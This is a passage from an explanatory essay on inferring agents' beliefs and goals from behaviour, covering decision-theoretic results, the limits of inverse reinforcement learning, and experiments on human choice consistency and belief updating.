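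Besides the action and the observation, the update must take as given that the system has not yet succeeded, even if the system has no way of knowing this and may already have succeeded. This unusual feature is called *value-laden filtering*.

They explain why with an example. The system succeeds at the first step with a probability of 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. It cannot tell which environment it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Only one success counts, so the system's choice matters only in Y. If A and B always work in their own environments, choosing A gives a 0.9 probability of at least one success, and choosing B guarantees one. Ordinary updating gives X a probability of 0.9, which seems to favour A. An observer who instead updates as if the first step had failed ascribes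 to the system certainty that it is in Y, and correctly predicts B.

Ordinary updating also works if the observer first rewrites the ascribed environment so that success can happen only once. X then keeps its probability of 0.9, but no action achieves anything there, so B is still best. The two observers ascribe very different probabilities to X but predict the same action.

The theorem guarantees that the updated ascription is permissible, but other ascriptions may be permissible too. McGregor and colleagues prove the theorem in their companion paper by *splicing* policies together. Suppose that after some sequence of events, another way of continuing would have a better chance of success. The system could have followed its original policy and switched to the better continuation only after that sequence. This spliced policy would have had a better chance of success from the start, so the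 original policy could not have been optimal.

### The absent-minded driver

The argument assumes that the spliced policy is available to the system, and a system with limited memory may be unable to carry it out. The absent-minded driver illustrates the problem. In the original puzzle, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997, he gets a payoff of 0 for leaving the motorway at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. Without a memory of earlier exits, he can choose only a single probability p of continuing at each one. His expected payoff is

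4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Suppose the driver has passed the first exit. If an observer updates the ascribed situation to place him at the second exit, leaving is worth 4 and continuing is worth 1, so the best policy is to always leave. But the driver doesn't know he has passed an exit, so he still continues with probability 2/3. The updated situation no longer explains his behaviour, although the original one did.

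The update fails for the same reason in the version that McGregor and colleagues use, where the driver's best strategy is to toss a coin at each exit.

This failure can occur without the driver's randomness. The same paper describes a task in which a system must begin with a special action and then always repeat whichever of n signals it received last. Doing this perfectly takes n + 1 memory states. The best system with only n states acts without randomness, but it has to use one state for two purposes, so it responds to the least valuable signal with the special action. After the first step, it would do better to repeat that signal too, but it can't change its policy. An observer who updated the ascription as if memory were unlimited would wrongly expect it to make that change.

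Some limited systems update in the right way. The theorem holds for any class of policies that contains every policy one can make by splicing its members together.

### Systems that perform well

If a system reliably keeps something within bounds, can an observer ascribe beliefs to it? Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a similar claim in 1970, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their theorem covered only regulators that are not needlessly complex. Control theorists later developed the *internal model principle*, a group of results according to which, under certain assumptions, a controller that can counteract disturbances contains a model of whatever produces them.

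A model in this sense is a simplified copy. Each state of the controller corresponds to a group of states of the environment, and the groups follow one another in the same order as the controller's states. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that any such model provides a consistent interpretation, with sets of possibilities in place of probabilities. In each state, the observer ascribes to the controller the belief that the environment is in one of the corresponding states. For example, a timer might lower a greenhouse blind at the same hour every day. When the timer reaches its noon position, an observer can ascribe to it the belief that it is noon on some day of the year.

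The theorem's ascribed beliefs never depend on what the controller observes, just as the timer does not respond to the sky. This follows from the assumption that the controller stops reacting to its inputs once it has reached its target. Baltieri and colleagues point out that many controllers violate this assumption, including any that must keep correcting for noise. To obtain a model of the environment alone, they must also assume that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system, which they find hard to justify. Without this second assumption, the model is of the whole system, including the controller.

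Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) did without these assumptions in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, for deterministic systems that move in discrete steps. The observer decides which combinations of system state and environment state are acceptable. The system is a good regulator if some non-empty set of acceptable combinations is closed, meaning that each combination in the set leads to a combination in the set.

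A thermostat provides a simple case. Suppose a room should stay between 19 and 25 degrees, and that it warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off. The thermostat receives a signal only at 22 degrees, when it turns the heater off, and at 20, when it turns the heater on. If it starts at 20 degrees with the heater on, four combinations repeat for ever:

| Heater | Temperatures that occur | Ascribed belief |
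|---|---|---|
| on | 20, 21 | "it is 20 or 21 degrees" |
| off | 22, 21 | "it is 21 or 22 degrees" |

For each state the thermostat can be in, the observer ascribes to it the belief that the temperature is one of those that occur with that state. Virgo and colleagues proved that a system is a good regulator exactly when beliefs ascribed in this way update consistently and always imply that the goal is met, leaving aside the empty case in which no state has any possibilities. If the system starts in one of the combinations in the set, the beliefs are also true.

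Virgo and colleagues use a looser notion of consistency than admissible belief change. Suppose the heater is on and the ascribed belief is "20 or 21". After one more step of heating, the temperature must be 21 or 22. If no signal arrives, it cannot be 22, so it must be 21. But the heater is still on, so the ascribed belief is again "20 or 21". Virgo and colleagues count this as forgetting. A new belief must include every remaining possibility but may include others, so the old belief and the observation do not determine the new belief.

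The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which does its job by staying where it is. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can ascribe to it a single, unchanging belief about the door. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. They contrast it with a detective, whose ascribed beliefs would change with each clue. Good performance guarantees that some interpretation exists, but this one doesn't help an observer predict the doorstop, because the ascribed belief is the same whatever happens to the door.

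## Why a model that fits past behaviour may still predict badly

A cyclist rides to work by the north path every morning, although it is usually slower. The north path takes 20 minutes. The south path takes 15, or 40 if the river has flooded it. Suppose she decides by maximin. At least two combinations of beliefs and goals explain her route:

- **Caution.** She cares only about time, and considers it plausible that the south path is flooded and plausible that it is open. Her worst case is 40 minutes on the south path and 20 on the north.
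- **Scenery.** She is sure that the south path is open, but the view on the north path is worth 10 minutes to her. The north path therefore costs her the equivalent of 10 minutes, and the south path 15.

One morning she hears on the radio that the south path is open. If she has been going north out of caution, she stops considering a flood plausible and goes south. If she has been going north for the scenery, she learns nothing new and goes north again. Her beliefs change admissibly in both cases, and neither case involves a revision state. So an observer who has chosen the wrong explanation will predict the wrong path even if both of Brafman and Tennenholtz's assumptions hold. Watching her for another thousand mornings without news of the river would not help the observer choose. Neither explanation is contrived, unlike the environments that give every system a goal.

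The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises the same difficulty for economists who read preferences directly from choices. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. She is still alive, and he doesn't prefer death to a life with her. To predict what he would do if he learned the truth, an observer has to know that he believed she was dead.

### The same moves, different predictions

Predictions also depend on how well the observer thinks the agent plans. Lang shows this with an agent that knows how nine places, A to I, are linked. It starts at A, which has links to B, C, D and F. The other links are C–D, C–E, D–G, E–G, G–I, F–H and H–I, so B is a dead end.

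The observer might assume that the agent always finds a shortest route, or only that it avoids redundant steps, meaning that it never takes a route that would still reach the goal with some of the moves left out. The weaker assumption suits an agent that plans imperfectly or doesn't mind a long walk. It also suits an observer who doesn't know how costly each link is. Separately, the observer has to decide whether the agent sticks to its original plan or may reconsider on the way. Three of Lang's cases give these predictions for the next move:

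| Goal | Moves so far | Shortest route, sticks to plan | Shortest route, may reconsider | No redundant steps, sticks to plan | No redundant steps, may reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | none | D | D | C, D or F | C, D or F |
| E | to F | none | A | H | A or H |
| G | to B | none | A | none | A |

When the agent wants to reach E, its shortest route is through C, so going to F was a mistake. Two observers who know this goal and have seen the move to F can still predict different next moves. One expects the agent to take the shortest route and thinks it may change its plan, so predicts that it will turn back to A. The other expects it to stick to its plan and avoid redundant steps, but not necessarily to take the shortest route, so predicts that it will continue to H and reach E by a longer route.

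In the last row, the agent has gone down the dead end, and an observer who doesn't allow for reconsidering can't predict what it will do next. As a compromise, Lang suggests assuming that the agent is sticking to a plan as long as some acceptable plan fits its behaviour, and allowing for reconsidering only when none does. Looser assumptions fit more behaviour but give weaker predictions. If the observer assumes only that the agent won't make its goal unreachable, every move on this map is possible.

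The observer may not know the goal either. Suppose the agent takes shortest routes to a single place and has moved to D. Its goal could be D, G or I. If it is D, the agent will now stop; otherwise it will go on to G. If the agent only avoids redundant steps, rather than taking shortest routes, its goal could also be E or H, among others.

If the agent goes from D to C instead, no goal is consistent with taking the shortest route, since it could have gone to C directly. The observer could ignore the earlier move and keep only the goals that fit the last one, C and E. Lang also sketches a way to rank goals by comparing the agent's route with the shortest one. Going through D and C makes the trip to E three moves long instead of two, a ratio of 1.5. Every other goal has a higher ratio, so E is the most plausible.

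Even more explanations fit when the observer knows neither the beliefs nor the goal. In another of Lang's examples, an agent checks whether lamp Y is on, finds that it is, and flips the switch of lamp X. Lang lists fifteen combinations of a belief and a goal that fit this behaviour. For example, the agent may have believed that X was off and wanted both lamps on, or believed that X was on and wanted only Y on. If it later finds both lamps on, it will leave them alone under the first explanation and switch X off under the second. Lang assumes that the agent's beliefs are never false, so an observer who could see lamp X could rule out one of these two explanations.

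### Separating goals from mistakes

In Lang's examples, the observer chooses a standard of rationality and keeps to it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could learn an agent's standard of rationality along with its goal. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents the goal, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's errors and biases. The pair fits the person if together they produce the person's policy.

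Without further restrictions, any reward function fits, because one can always define a planner that follows the observed policy whatever the reward. The usual response is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

Suppose a man plays chess badly. The reasonable explanation is that he wants to win and makes certain kinds of mistake. But other explanations fit every move he would ever make:

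- he has no goal, and his planner makes these moves regardless;
- he wants to make exactly the moves he makes, and his planner always picks the most rewarding move;
- he wants to lose, and his planner pursues any goal in the way the reasonable planner would pursue its opposite.

The explanation that gives the man no goal and the one that rewards each move he actually makes are both nearly as short as any explanation can be. The shortest program for a planner and reward function that fit his behaviour can produce his policy by running the planner on the reward, and a few more lines turn that policy into either explanation. The explanation on which he wants to lose is about as long as the reasonable one, because it adds only two minus signs.

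Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable explanation is longer than the shortest ones because it must also specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain, for instance, why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and a person's own judgment may change over time.

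This part of the argument is a conjecture. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. They assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as finding the largest number in a list. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity gives little reason to think the man wants to win rather than lose.

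The result bears less on prediction than it may seem to. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the man's whole policy, so all the explanations predict the same moves. But they imply different ways of helping him, since an assistant that believed he wanted to lose would help him lose. An assistant with no idea what he wants has no safe policy either, because whatever it does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

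The explanations would also predict different moves if the man's planning improved. Chess lessons that made him better at getting what he wants would lead him to win more often if he wants to win, and to lose more often if he wants to lose.

Yet people judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", not drawn from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Brafman and Tennenholtz's observer makes an assumption of this kind by naming a decision criterion in advance.

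### Different beliefs, same choices

Philosophers have raised a related objection to reading beliefs from representation theorems. The classic theorems establish a unique set of probabilities only among models that rank options by expected utility. Lyle Zynda pointed out that a model with a different ranking rule can produce the same preferences from different beliefs.

Suppose one observer ascribes to a man a probability of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather. A second observer measures strength of belief from 1 to 10 by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1, which gives 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for dry weather. These strengths are not probabilities on any scale, because they add up to 11, while certainty is 10. The second observer says that the man scores each option by multiplying its utility in each kind of weather by the strength of belief minus 1, then adding the results. Every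 option then scores nine times its expected utility, so the ranking of options stays the same.

This freedom does not affect predictions, provided the second observer also translates Bayes' rule to the new scale. It does matter to anyone who wants to know what the man actually believes. Meacham and Weisberg's Sherlock Holmes, who acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences, presents the same kind of problem. The cyclist's case is different because the two explanations of her route imply different choices once she hears the news.

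### Goals that fit until the surroundings change

Fixing the decision rule still leaves several possible goals. Suppose a man walks down Left Street every morning to a café at the far end, although he could take Right Street. A reward that comes one step later counts for 0.9 of its value. Two observers explain his choice differently:

| | Reward for Left Street | Reward for Right Street | Reward for the café | Total value of going left | Total value of going right |
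|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He likes the café | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 5 |
| He likes the street | 9 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

Both observers assign the same totals, so they expect the same number of lapses even if the man is Boltzmann-rational and sometimes takes the worse option. But if the café moves to the end of Right Street, the observer who thinks he likes the café will calculate that going right is worth 5 + 9 = 14 to him and going left is worth 0, and will predict that he goes right. The other observer will still predict that he goes left.

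This example follows a general recipe. Take any function h that gives a number to each state. If r is a reward function that fits, then so is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (the expected value of h in the next state) − h(s),

where s is the current state, a is the action and β is the discount factor, here 0.9. Setting h to 10 at the café and 0 elsewhere turns the first row of the table into the second. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the reward for each state and action is never known more precisely than this, however rich the data.

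The problem is worse if the beliefs are unknown too. Rawat and Rust (2026) calculate in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with ten states and two actions, the policy provides 10 numbers, while the rewards, beliefs and discount factor together contain 211 unknowns. They also note that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it always fits the observed behaviour perfectly.

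To get a single answer, economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in each state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that this normalisation selects one of the reward functions that fit. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model may still fit past behaviour perfectly but predict badly when circumstances change. However, some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits. For example, if Right Street became so ugly that walking down it was worth nothing, both observers would still predict that the man goes left.

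A similar problem arises with people who don't discount the future at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that observers generally cannot use inverse reinforcement learning to learn enough about such agents' goals to identify the best policy for them. This ambiguity remains even if the observer has the right model of how they discount, so it adds to any errors from using the wrong model.

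### Beliefs about untried circumstances

Even if an observer knows an agent's goal and the agent is right about everything it has experienced, the observer may still be unable to tell what the agent believes about new circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, a red pill and a blue pill. Two in five patients have blood pressure at level 1, and the rest are at level 0. At level 1, the red pill works for everyone and the blue pill works for half. At level 0, each pill works for a third of patients. The AI knows all this and wants to help as many patients as possible.

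The hospital now considers using the AI for patients who also take a drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. There are no data on how the three in five patients who would otherwise be at level 0 will respond to either pill. The AI could have either of two models of the world, both of which fit everything it has seen and done. In the first, the red pill works for two of those three patients and the blue pill for none, so red would help four in five patients overall and blue only one, and the AI would choose red. In the second, the blue pill works for all three and the red pill for none, so blue would help four in five overall and red only two, and the AI would choose blue.

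Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for ruling an option out. In this example, the observer can rule out a pill only if its best possible result is worse than the other pill's worst. The red pill helps at least two patients in five, but the blue pill might help as many as four in five, so the observer can rule out neither.

Suppose instead that nine in ten patients had been at level 1 in the past, with the same success rates at that level. The red pill would then help at least 90 per cent of patients, and the blue pill at most 45 + 10 = 55 per cent, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose blue. The more common the new circumstances were in the past, the more an observer can predict.

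Bellot and colleagues also proved that if the AI knows that something has changed but not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Their bounds widen if the AI's beliefs about its past environment may be slightly wrong. In the original example, the red pill's perceived advantage, measured as a difference in success rates, lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Allowing an error of 0.1 in the AI's probabilities widens the range to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the AI is pursuing a different measure of health from the recorded one, and the observer doesn't know how the two are related, no useful bounds remain.

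### Remedies and what they assume

The algorithm for finding admissible beliefs ascribes as little as possible to the agent, and Brafman and Tennenholtz call its result the *most general belief assignment*. To use the algorithm, the observer must know the agent's goal and decision criterion. It avoids ascribing certainty without evidence, but its predictions are not always cautious. Suppose a man who decides by maximin takes his umbrella, and that his choice makes sense both if he is sure of rain and if he considers rain and dry weather plausible. The most general assignment includes both kinds of weather. If he hates glare, an observer who uses this assignment will predict that he also packs sunglasses, which is wrong if he is sure of rain.

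The same can happen with goals. Lang proved that if an agent takes shortest routes and two goals fit its behaviour, the goal of reaching either also fits. For the agent that moved to D, the most general of the goals described above is therefore "D, G or I". An agent with that goal has already achieved it, so the observer must predict that it will stop, which is wrong if the agent is on its way to G.

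The two criteria that Brafman and Tennenholtz proposed in 1997 can leave the observer with a single model, which gives a definite prediction. But the rejected models fitted the past behaviour equally well, so the prediction is reliable only if the agents in question tend to be of the kind the criteria favour.

Watching the agent in different environments can help identify its goal. Seeing where the man goes one morning after the café has moved could settle whether he likes the café or the street. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. The observer must assume that the agent's goal stays the same, that the agent knows how each environment works, and that the observer's model of its planning is right. If the man hasn't heard that the café has moved,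 he will go left as usual, and the observer will wrongly conclude that he likes Left Street.

Observing an agent in different environments doesn't help if its planner is completely unknown, because the bad chess player who wants to win and the one who wants to lose would behave identically in all of them. Even when the kind of planner is specified, several goals may still fit the behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers agents that weigh the benefit of information against the cost of acquiring it. Observing such an agent in two or more environments yields a set of possible utilities and information costs.

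*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists extra environments as one way to narrow down a reward. It applies the point to AI systems trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. This training can produce useful behaviour, but the comparisons only partly determine the reward and provide no evidence about kinds of answer that nobody compared.

Sometimes the goal is obvious beforehand. Professional tennis players, for example, presumably want to win the game they are serving. Rawat and Rust describe work in which Anderson and colleagues took this goal as known and made some assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, which let them infer how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning.

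Economists more often assume the opposite, *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate the beliefs from data on what actually happens and infer the goals from behaviour. This works badly for misinformed people. If the south path almost never floods, an observer who assumes rational expectations will conclude that the cyclist likes the scenery, even if she takes the north path only because of an old rumour about the river.

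## Experiments with people: consistent choice and belief updating

Experiments can measure how well people meet the two conditions for predicting their behaviour from ascribed beliefs and goals: consistent choice and methodical belief change. Most people choose much more consistently than they would at random, though few are perfectly consistent. When they update their beliefs, they seldom follow Bayes' rule exactly, but many of their departures from it follow a regular pattern.

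### Testing for consistent preferences

The shopper's choices of rice and lentils violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If a person's choices satisfy GARP, some utility function fits all of them. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested 1,182 adults from a representative panel of the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands.

Each participant made 25 choices online. In each round they saw a line on a graph and chose a position on it, which divided a budget between a blue account and a red one. For example, one line offered 20 blue points and 41 red, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red. The computer then selected one account, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end it picked one round at random and paid a quarter of a euro per point. The slope of the line determined how many points in one account a participant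 had to give up for each extra point in the other. It changed from round to round, so participants had many opportunities to contradict themselves.

Only 269 of them, or 22.8 per cent, never violated GARP. A pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish small inconsistencies from large ones, so Choi and colleagues also scored how close each person came to consistency, using an index Afriat devised in 1972. Under this index, a choice reveals a preference only if the rejected bundle cost no more than a fraction e of what the person spent. The score is the largest e at which no violation remains. In both of the shopper's weeks, the rejected bundle cost £6 and she spent £9, so her score is 6/9, or 0.67. Someone with a score of 0.95 becomes consistent once the observer disregards savings of less than 5 per cent.

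The average score was 0.881 and the median 0.93. About 45 per cent of participants scored above 0.95, which the economist Hal Varian had suggested as a threshold. For comparison, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who picked points on the lines at random. All of them violated GARP, and their average score was 0.659. Only about 5 per cent of them scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants.

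Another measure is the largest number of a person's choices that a single utility function can fit. On average this was about 22 of the 25, although for a few participants the figure is only an upper bound.

An observer can't tell from a low score whether the person misjudged the payoffs, used a rule of thumb, or wanted different things in different rounds. The cause matters because the observer can still ascribe a stable goal to someone who makes occasional slips, but not to someone whose goals keep changing.

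Participants under 35 averaged 0.920, and those aged 65 or over averaged 0.843. In an earlier laboratory study, 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954 over 50 choices. An observer who relied on student samples would therefore overestimate how consistent most people are. Choi and colleagues also found that people who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. This suggests that the score reflects something that lasts beyond the experiment.

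Choices can satisfy GARP without making much sense. A person who puts every point in the blue account is consistent, because a preference for blue points explains all their choices. Yet whenever blue points are more expensive, they could have had more points, with the same chance of being paid, by choosing the red account. Twenty-nine participants chose the same end of the line almost every time.

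To test whether people cared only about the money, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a copy in which the two accounts were swapped. If someone does not care which account the money comes from, the combined set should be consistent too. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Adding choices can never raise a score, so random choosers could not have averaged more than 0.659 on this test. People still did better than chance, but an observer who assumes that they value only money will find more inconsistency in their choices.

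Participants in this experiment knew the chances, so it did not test whether people's choices fit a single set of beliefs. *Decision making under uncertainty* (2019) applied the stricter standard of subjective expected utility, the model in Savage's theorem. The results were the same in a laboratory and in a large panel survey, although the two groups of participants were very different. Violations varied with financial literacy and income, but not with age.

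### The disjunction effect

If a person would make the same choice whichever way a piece of information turned out, closure under unions requires them to make that choice without the information too. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Shafir (1992) reported cases in which people violated this requirement.

In one problem, participants imagined that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and decided whether to play it again. These percentages agreed to play:

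| Participants | Told they had won | Told they had lost | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 98 people each time | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| Three separate groups of 71 | 69% | 57% | 38% |

If a person would play again after learning either result, but refuses when not told which it was, their choices violate both closure under unions and the sure-thing principle. So neither maximin nor expected utility can represent them.

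The percentages alone don't prove that anyone chose in this way. In the three separate groups, the proportion who would have played after both a win and a loss could be as low as 69 + 57 − 100 = 26 per cent. If all of these people and some of the others also played when not told the result, 38 per cent could have played without a single violation. Researchers therefore have to compare each person's answers across the three versions. Among the 98 people who answered all three, the most common pattern was to accept after a win, accept after a loss and refuse when the result was unknown.

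Tversky and Shafir suggested that people had good but different reasons to play in each case. A winner can afford to lose some of the winnings, and a loser wants to recover the loss. Someone who doesn't know the result has neither reason and may be reluctant to think through both cases. If this is right, an observer could use the effect to predict refusals where the reasons for the two cases differ.

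The effect has not replicated consistently. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated the study with 890 people and did not find the effect for the gamble, but did find it for a problem about a holiday. In that problem, people imagine they have just taken a difficult exam. They can buy a cheap holiday, turn it down, or pay a small fee to decide after the results come out. Anyone who would buy the holiday whether they had passed or failed gains nothing by waiting, so the fee is wasted.

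FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that the size of the holiday effect was 0.22 in the original study and 0.30 in the replication, on a scale from 0 to 1. An observer has some reason to expect people to pay for useless information, but much less reason to expect them to refuse the second gamble.

### Conservatism and base-rate neglect

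In experiments on belief change, researchers usually ask people for probabilities and compare the answers with Bayes' rule. The psychologist Ward Edwards did this in the 1960s with bags of poker chips. Suppose one bag is 70 per cent red and 30 per cent blue, and another is the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The odds are therefore (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97 per cent. Edwards reported that people typically answered between 70 and 80 per cent. He called this *conservatism*, because their beliefs moved in the right direction but not far enough.

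Later experiments mostly had similar results. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, cite Daniel Benjamin's survey of 500 sets of experimental conditions from 21 papers, which found that reading too little into evidence was "by far the dominant direction of bias".

*Base-rate neglect* is a different error, in which people give too little weight to what they knew beforehand. In a well-known problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The probability that it was blue is

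0.8 × 0.15 / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85) = 0.41.

Many people answer 80 per cent, as though the number of blue cabs in the city did not matter.

A simple model covers both errors. It measures beliefs in log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so that a probability of 50 per cent counts as 0:

new log odds = α × old log odds + β × strength of the evidence.

Under Bayes' rule, α and β are both 1. A conservative person has a β below 1, and a person who neglects base rates has an α below 1.

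Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, point out that someone who neglects base rates may become less confident after seeing evidence for what they believe. Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 1, and a woman is 95 per cent sure that it will rain. She then sees a weak sign of rain, which would have moved her to 55 per cent if she had started at 50. Her old log odds were 2.94 and the sign adds 0.20, so her new log odds are 0.8 × 2.94 + 0.20 = 2.56, which makes her only 93 per cent sure. An observer who assumed Bayes' rule would predict that she became more confident, but one who knew her α and β would predict the fall to 93 per cent.

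### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had found conservatism because they used strong evidence. In the surveyed experiments with a single draw, the evidence pointed to the right answer at least 60 per cent of the time.

A similar experiment with 500 people used a much wider range of evidence. One deck had more spades than diamonds, and the other had the reverse proportions. The computer picked a deck at random and showed a card from it, and participants gave the probability that it had picked each deck. They did this twelve times with different decks, and better answers raised their chance of a bonus. Because the decks were equally likely to be picked, the correct probability for the deck with more of the card's suit was the proportion of that suit in it.

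If S is the true strength of the evidence in log odds, the curve that best fitted the average response was

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76.

A participant who perceived exactly this strength would answer as follows:

| Proportion of the suit in the deck | Answer by Bayes' rule | Answer by the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% |
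| 95% | 95% | 88% |

People overreacted to evidence weaker than about 64 per cent and underreacted to stronger evidence. They treated the weakest evidence as if it had more than twice its actual strength, and the strongest as if it had about two-thirds of its actual strength.

Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people know which way the evidence points but have only a rough impression of its strength. A sensible person who distrusts that impression will adjust it towards a typical strength, and so overestimate the strength of weak evidence and underestimate that of strong evidence. In their model, the exponent of 0.76 means that people act as if about a quarter of the variation in their impressions were error.

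A second experiment, with another 500 people, varied the prior probability by using two, three or four decks. The pattern was the same. Base-rate neglect was slight, and much less than in the cab problem. People gave their prior a weight of 0.98, which is like treating a prior of 25 per cent as 25.4 per cent. One reason may be that participants could see the prior as a number of decks.

The pattern also appeared when nobody gave the participants any numbers. Five hundred basketball fans estimated a team's chances of winning before and after it scored in an imaginary game. Early in a game, a basket is weak evidence of who will win, but it can be strong evidence near the end. On average the fans overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, switching from one to the other in the third.

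How people update their beliefs depends on the task as well as the evidence. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) reports that people given the same information underreacted when inferring the underlying state but overreacted when forecasting outcomes. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) notes that forecasters of economic and financial variables mostly overreact, particularly at long horizons. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) attributes such differences to limits on attention and on how precisely people process information. Its model predicts overreaction in complex environments. An observer who learned a person's bias from card decks could therefore be wrong about even the direction of the bias in that person's forecasts.

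### How much beliefs should move

Researchers can calculate the right answer in experiments with card decks, but they can seldom do so for beliefs about an election or a war. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only a record of the beliefs. It is based on the principle that someone who changes their mind a lot should, on average, be learning a lot.

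For a belief with probability π, they define uncertainty as π × (1 − π). This is 0.25 at a probability of 50 per cent and zero at certainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the belief. For a Bayesian with a correct view of how the evidence arises,

expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty.

If a person starts at 50 per cent and eventually learns the truth, the total expected movement is 0.25, whether the news comes all at once or in small pieces.

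Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the rule with two tosses of a fair coin and a person's belief that both will land heads:

| Tosses | Belief before, between and after | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

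The proof takes one line of algebra. If a belief changes from π to π′, then

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2π − 1) × (π − π′).

A Bayesian's next belief equals their present one on average, since otherwise they should already have changed their mind. The average of π − π′ is therefore zero at every value of π, and so is the average of the whole expression. It follows from the formula that if movement is too high on average, beliefs tend to drift back towards 50 per cent.

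An observer can sometimes reject Bayesian updating from a single record. Movement is never negative, so if its average is 0.25, it can reach 5 at most one time in twenty. Augenblick and Rabin lower this limit to about 2.07. A person whose belief keeps swinging between 40 and 60 per cent adds 0.04 with each swing, so they pass the limit after about 52 swings. But the observer cannot reject a single record for too little movement. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one raises his chances slightly, so if he never makes one, a Bayesian will become certain of his victory in tiny steps, with little total movement.

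The test also cannot detect an error in a change that starts from a belief of 50 per cent, because 2π − 1 is then zero. It would have found no errors in the first card experiment, where every participant started at 50 per cent.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who made about 593,000 probability forecasts about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20 per cent more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and 64 per cent of the forecasters showed some excess movement. Random reporting errors could also inflate the measured movement, but to explain the whole excess they would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the true belief was 50 per cent, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible.

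Prices on a betting exchange followed the rule more closely. Across about 286,000 sporting events, the probabilities implied by the prices moved 4.6 per cent too much, and only 1.2 per cent too much when the smallest trades were excluded. Errors that make individuals hard to predict may partly cancel out in a market.

### Methodical without being Bayesian

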